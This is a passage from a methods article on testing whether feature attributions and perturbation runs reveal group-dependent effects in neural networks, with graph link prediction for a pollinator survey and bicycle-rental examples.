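Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get an IG score of +1. Raising $x$ to 1.1 changes the first prediction to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so the second model has a negative slope despite its positive score.

The construction also works in reverse. If the second model returned 3 at the baseline and fell to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, its score would be −2, although its behaviour near $x=1$ would be unchanged. By choosing how the model behaves between the baseline and the interval, one can combine any score with any local behaviour. The general proof does this for models with many features.

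This worst-case result doesn't show how often trained networks behave like $f_B$. Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a simple family of models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and conclude that at $x=1$ the score and the slope have different signs in at least a quarter of the models. Their stated condition, that $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline, doesn't quite guarantee this. With $n=2$ and a baseline that is +0.87 or −0.87 equally often, the signs differ in 31% of models, but with a baseline fixed at +0.87 they differ in only about 1%.

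In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test examples per network. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether the output was higher on average above or below the original value. They then tested whether the attribution scores predicted which side was higher. In a second task, they tested whether the scores could be used to tell if the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

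SHAP and IG almost always performed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. IG generally did worse with a baseline of zero (the average of the rescaled tabular data) than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. This fits the earlier simulations, in which centred features lost their sign.

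There are two exceptions. In a linear model, all these methods give the exact effect if the user divides an IG or SHAP score by the feature's distance from the baseline. In any smooth model, the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change, while complete and linear methods can still fail.

### Two runs of the model

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model repeatedly at nearby inputs. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the question. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five random queries. For ten features that may change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, detection takes roughly 20,000 queries.

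A named group and a fixed step make the problem much easier, because two runs are enough. Let $X$ be the table of node features and $X^{+}$ the same table with $h$ added to feature $j$ for every node in group $k$. All edges, and all other features, stay as they are. If $p_i$ is the average predicted probability of a link between node $i$ and its possible partners, the analyst records

$$D_{\text{in}}=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\left[p_i(X^{+})-p_i(X)\right],\qquad D_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{n-n_k}\sum_{i\notin k}\left[p_i(X^{+})-p_i(X)\right]$$

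where $n$ is the number of nodes that have the feature and $n_k$ the number of those in the group. The change in connectivity is the average of the two, weighted by group size. Unlike deleting the group, this keeps every node in place and measures its response to a feature.

A model that has learned the opposite effects in the earlier example predicts $\sigma(x)$ in group 1 and $\sigma(-x)$ in group 2. The groups are the same size, and $x$ has a standard normal distribution in both. Raising $x$ by 0.5 gives these changes in the predictions.

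| Group with the raised feature | Change in group 1 | Change in group 2 | Change in connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Group 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Both | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

The test recovers both signs and gives the sizes in usable units. Grad also does well, with average slopes of +0.21 and −0.21 that predict the same changes as the test for a step of 0.5. IG with a baseline of zero gives both groups a score of 0. In the last row, raising the feature everywhere leaves the model's output unchanged, which is why the groups must change separately and why connectivity alone is not enough.

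The pollinator study's encoder averages early, so it would produce a different table. Suppose there are two groups of 500 row nodes, each row node has 50 of 100 possible partners, and we ignore ReLU. Raising the feature by one unit in group 1 shifts the blended value that reaches each node by 0.501 in group 1 and by 0.500 in group 2. $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ would then be almost equal. This is a warning that the model barely connects a group's feature with that group's own links, which an attribution score for connectivity wouldn't show.

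Anakok and colleagues set aside most perturbation methods because these are designed for classification and explain predictions by nodes or subgraphs instead of node features. Subtracting one run's predictions from another's works outside classification and can measure the effect of a node feature. Their model for the survey already computes the required quantity, since it averages the predicted probabilities over the sessions of each plant. $D_{\text{in}}$ for viburnums is the viburnum average in the second run minus that in the first. Testing all 21 features other than the genus labels in every genus takes 1,744 runs, including one with the original data, and no retraining.

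The model draws its node vectors at random, so both runs should use the mean vectors or the same random draws. If the input contains group-specific copies of a feature, the copy for group $k$ has to change too.

### Finding groups whose effects differ

Genus is an obvious way to group sessions, but the important difference may be between other groups, such as gardens and farmland. Researchers have developed methods that search for such groups in tabular data, where each row is a separate case.

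Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, start with one curve per case. The curve shows the model's prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their values. Averaging all the curves gives a partial dependence plot, which hides opposite effects in the same way as a group score that mixes two groups. REPID instead subtracts each curve's own average, leaving only its shape $c_i(t)$, and uses a decision tree to divide the cases into regions $R$ with similar shapes. Each split minimises

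$$\sum_R\sum_{i\in R}\sum_t\left(c_i(t)-\bar c_R(t)\right)^2$$

where $\bar c_R$ is the average shape in the region. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all the shapes are the same and there is nothing to split.

In one simulation, the slope of a feature is −8, 0, +8 or +16, depending on two other features. The average slope is +4, which is wrong for all four groups. REPID identified both of those other features from the predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. REPID's splits removed 97.5% of the variation between the shapes.

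A REPID tree is built for only one feature of interest. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which looks for regions that suit several features at once and can also use other kinds of effect curve. In a test with planted slopes of +3 and −3 and a nearly flat average curve, GADGET found the right split and recovered both slopes. With Shapley values it found the same split, but the slopes were only half as large because a Shapley value divides an interaction equally between the two features involved. In an earlier example, IG likewise assigned half of temperature's credit to a group label.

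Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and GADGET split the data by whether the day was a working day. On working days, rentals peak in the rush hours and dip around noon. On other days the pattern is roughly the opposite. Neither pattern is visible in the average curve. This one split removed 88% of the variation in the effects of the hour and the working-day label.

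In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) present a Python package that automates the search. They analysed the same rentals with a neural network, and one average curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Adding regional curves raised this to 90.2%. For the hour, the typical deviation of an individual effect from its curve fell from 96 to 55 rentals. The explained variance is useful to report because it shows how much of the variation in the network's predictions the curves leave out, but it doesn't measure how well the curves match the data.

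A simpler approach is to change a feature by a fixed amount and search for groups using the resulting change in the prediction. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, call this change a forward marginal effect and average it within subgroups. They used a random forest to predict daily rentals and raised the temperature by 5 °C. Predicted rentals rose by 307 on average, but the effects had a standard deviation of 611. A decision tree then split the days at about 16 °C. Predicted rentals rose by an average of 728 on cooler days and fell by an average of 196 on warmer days.

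This change of sign between groups isn't necessarily a group-dependent effect in the sense used here, because the groups are defined by temperature itself and a single curve with a peak would produce the same change. The distinction matters for plants that flower at different times. Suppose a model predicts $12-0.1(t-16)^2$ insect taxa per session at temperature $t$, for every genus. Raising the temperature by 5 °C adds 2.5 taxa for a spring genus observed at 11 °C and removes 7.5 for a summer genus observed at 21 °C. Both results are correct for the days observed, but the two genera respond to temperature in the same way. Starting from 16 °C, the same increase removes 2.5 taxa for each. It is therefore worth running the test from both the actual values and a common starting value.

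Searching for groups is also less practical with many categories. REPID tries every way of dividing a categorical feature in two, and 83 genera allow about $5\times10^{24}$ divisions. If each session has a single number, such as the change after a fixed step, one can sort the genera by their average change and check only 82 divisions.

### When nodes affect each other's predictions

Changing one row of a table doesn't affect a model's predictions for the other rows, but changing one node's features in a graph also affects the predictions for its neighbours, through message passing. *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction* (Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak, 2025) examines how this affects accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE divides a feature's range into intervals, averages how much the prediction changes when each case moves from one end of its own interval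 to the other, and adds up these averages across the intervals.

They compared an exact version, which changes one node at a time, with a faster one that changes all sampled nodes in an interval at once. The data included a citation network of 159,734 papers on artificial intelligence, where the feature was the share of authors at big technology companies. The two versions' curves did not differ significantly, but the exact version was more stable for small samples.

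This encouraging result may not carry over to whole groups. Because the samples contained at most 1,024 nodes and the average paper in the network has only about three citation links, few of the changed nodes would have been close to each other. By contrast, raising the temperature for a common genus in the pollinator survey changes many sessions that share insects.

Changing nodes together also measures a different effect from changing them one at a time. In the benchmark proposed above, each outcome is the node's own effect plus half the average effect of its neighbours. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, half of every node's neighbours are in each group, and the model has learned the formula exactly. Raising a feature by one unit in a whole group gives these changes per node.

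| Effect of the feature | Group with the raised feature | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 in A, −2 in B | A | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| +2 in A, −2 in B | B | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| +2 in A, 0 in B | A | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| +2 in A, 0 in B | B | 0 | 0 |

If the feature changed at only one node in A, that node's prediction would rise by 2.0 instead of 2.5, because the other 0.5 comes from neighbours in the same group. Both numbers are correct, but 2.0 applies when one session is unusually warm, and 2.5 applies when the weather is warmer at every plant of the genus.

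Spillover becomes misleading when both groups change at once. With the second feature, predictions in B would rise by 0.5 entirely because of neighbours in A, but an analyst might conclude that the feature has an effect in B. Changing one group at a time and reporting both $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ avoids this mistake.

The exact version changes the temperature of each session separately, which would take more than 26,000 runs for this survey. A random sample of sessions from each genus should be enough to show how much the two kinds of change differ.

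### Impossible days, step sizes and retraining

Changing the features can create conditions that never occur. A session at 25 °C in early March may lie far outside the training data, where the model's prediction is mostly extrapolation. Land-use shares cause a different problem because they can't add up to more than one. If the urban share rises, another share has to fall, and the result depends on which one does.

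Correlated features make this worse. In one of GADGET's tests, the feature of interest had a correlation of 0.9 with the feature that reversed its effect. When Herbinger and colleagues used partial dependence, which varies the feature of interest across its whole range for every case, the first split was on the correct feature in 21 of 30 neural-network runs. With ALE, which changes the feature only slightly, the first split was correct in all 30. Löwe and colleagues' package can leave out cases that move outside the observed ranges, and in the temperature example this excluded 48 of 731 days. But the filter checks each feature's range separately, so it would keep a January day with a July temperature.

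Small steps reduce extrapolation but describe only a small part of the curve. Löwe and colleagues measure how well a straight line fits the model's output along the step, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 or less means the line is no better than a constant. The measure averaged only 0.36 for a joint change of +5 °C and −10 percentage points of humidity, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a constant effect per degree. An analyst could report results for two or three step sizes in both directions, including one small enough to compare with Grad. If the small step's result differs from Grad's, the cause is probably an error in the code or a problem with the noise that Grad adds.

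The result can also change when the model is retrained. In setting 1.B, the sign of the reversing feature's slope appeared to vary by chance between networks, and the test would reproduce whichever sign the tested network had. Repeating the test on 30 trained networks would expose this variation. Training each network on a new random sample of the sessions would also capture variation due to the data, which changing only the starting weights would miss. The groups that a tree finds can be even less stable than the effects, so they need the same check.

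Finally, even a perfectly executed test measures only how the model's prediction changes, which may differ from the real effect of changing the feature. Löwe and colleagues' forest predicts 108 more bike rentals a day when humidity falls by 10 percentage points, but temperature affects both humidity and people's willingness to cycle, so lowering humidity alone might not change rentals by that amount.

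### When the answer is flat

If the test returns almost the same small number for viburnums and teasels, warmth may have similar effects on their visitors. Or the effects may differ, but the network never learned the difference, either because it could not represent it or because it could predict the links without it.

A simulation can help separate these explanations. The analyst keeps the real sessions with their genera, dates, temperatures and landscapes, and replaces only the recorded insects. The simulated insects follow a rule in which warmth raises the number of taxa at some genera and lowers it at others, by enough to matter to an ecologist. The analyst then trains the same kind of network on these data and repeats the test. If the simulated changes are +0.10 and −0.10 but the network returns +0.01 for both, its flat result on the real data is no evidence about the insects. That result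 is much stronger evidence if the network recovers the simulated changes.

An ordinary regression provides a second check. For group $g$, it can take the form

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\alpha_g+\beta_g x_i+\text{other features}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that session $i$ records a given taxon. Each group has its own slope $\beta_g$, so the regression can represent opposite effects by design. In the example with $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(-x)$, with 500 nodes per group and 100 possible partners each, it would estimate the slopes of +1 and −1 with a standard error of about 0.01. Applying the same step of 0.5 to the fitted regression gives +0.10 and −0.10, which can be compared directly with the network's answer.

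In real sessions, the taxa are not independent, so the standard errors need to allow for that, and genera with few sessions need slopes that are pulled towards the average. Curved effects need more than one slope per genus. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) offers one way to handle them, with a model that adds up one curve per feature but can use different curves in different regions. On the bicycle data, it closed 83% of the gap in prediction error between a model with one curve per feature and a model that also includes pairs of features. However, it uses a flexible reference model to find its regions and can't discover interactions that the reference model has missed. If the graph network were the reference, any interaction it had missed would stay hidden, so it is safer to fit the genus-specific terms directly to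 the records.

If the regression shows opposite slopes and the network doesn't, the next step is to check whether the genus-specific terms improve predictions for sessions left out of the fitting. If they do, the network has probably failed to learn a real pattern. If only the network shows opposite effects, they could reflect something the regression leaves out, such as which insects the sessions share. They could also be an artefact. The benchmark's control, which has the same planted effect in every group, would help to detect this.
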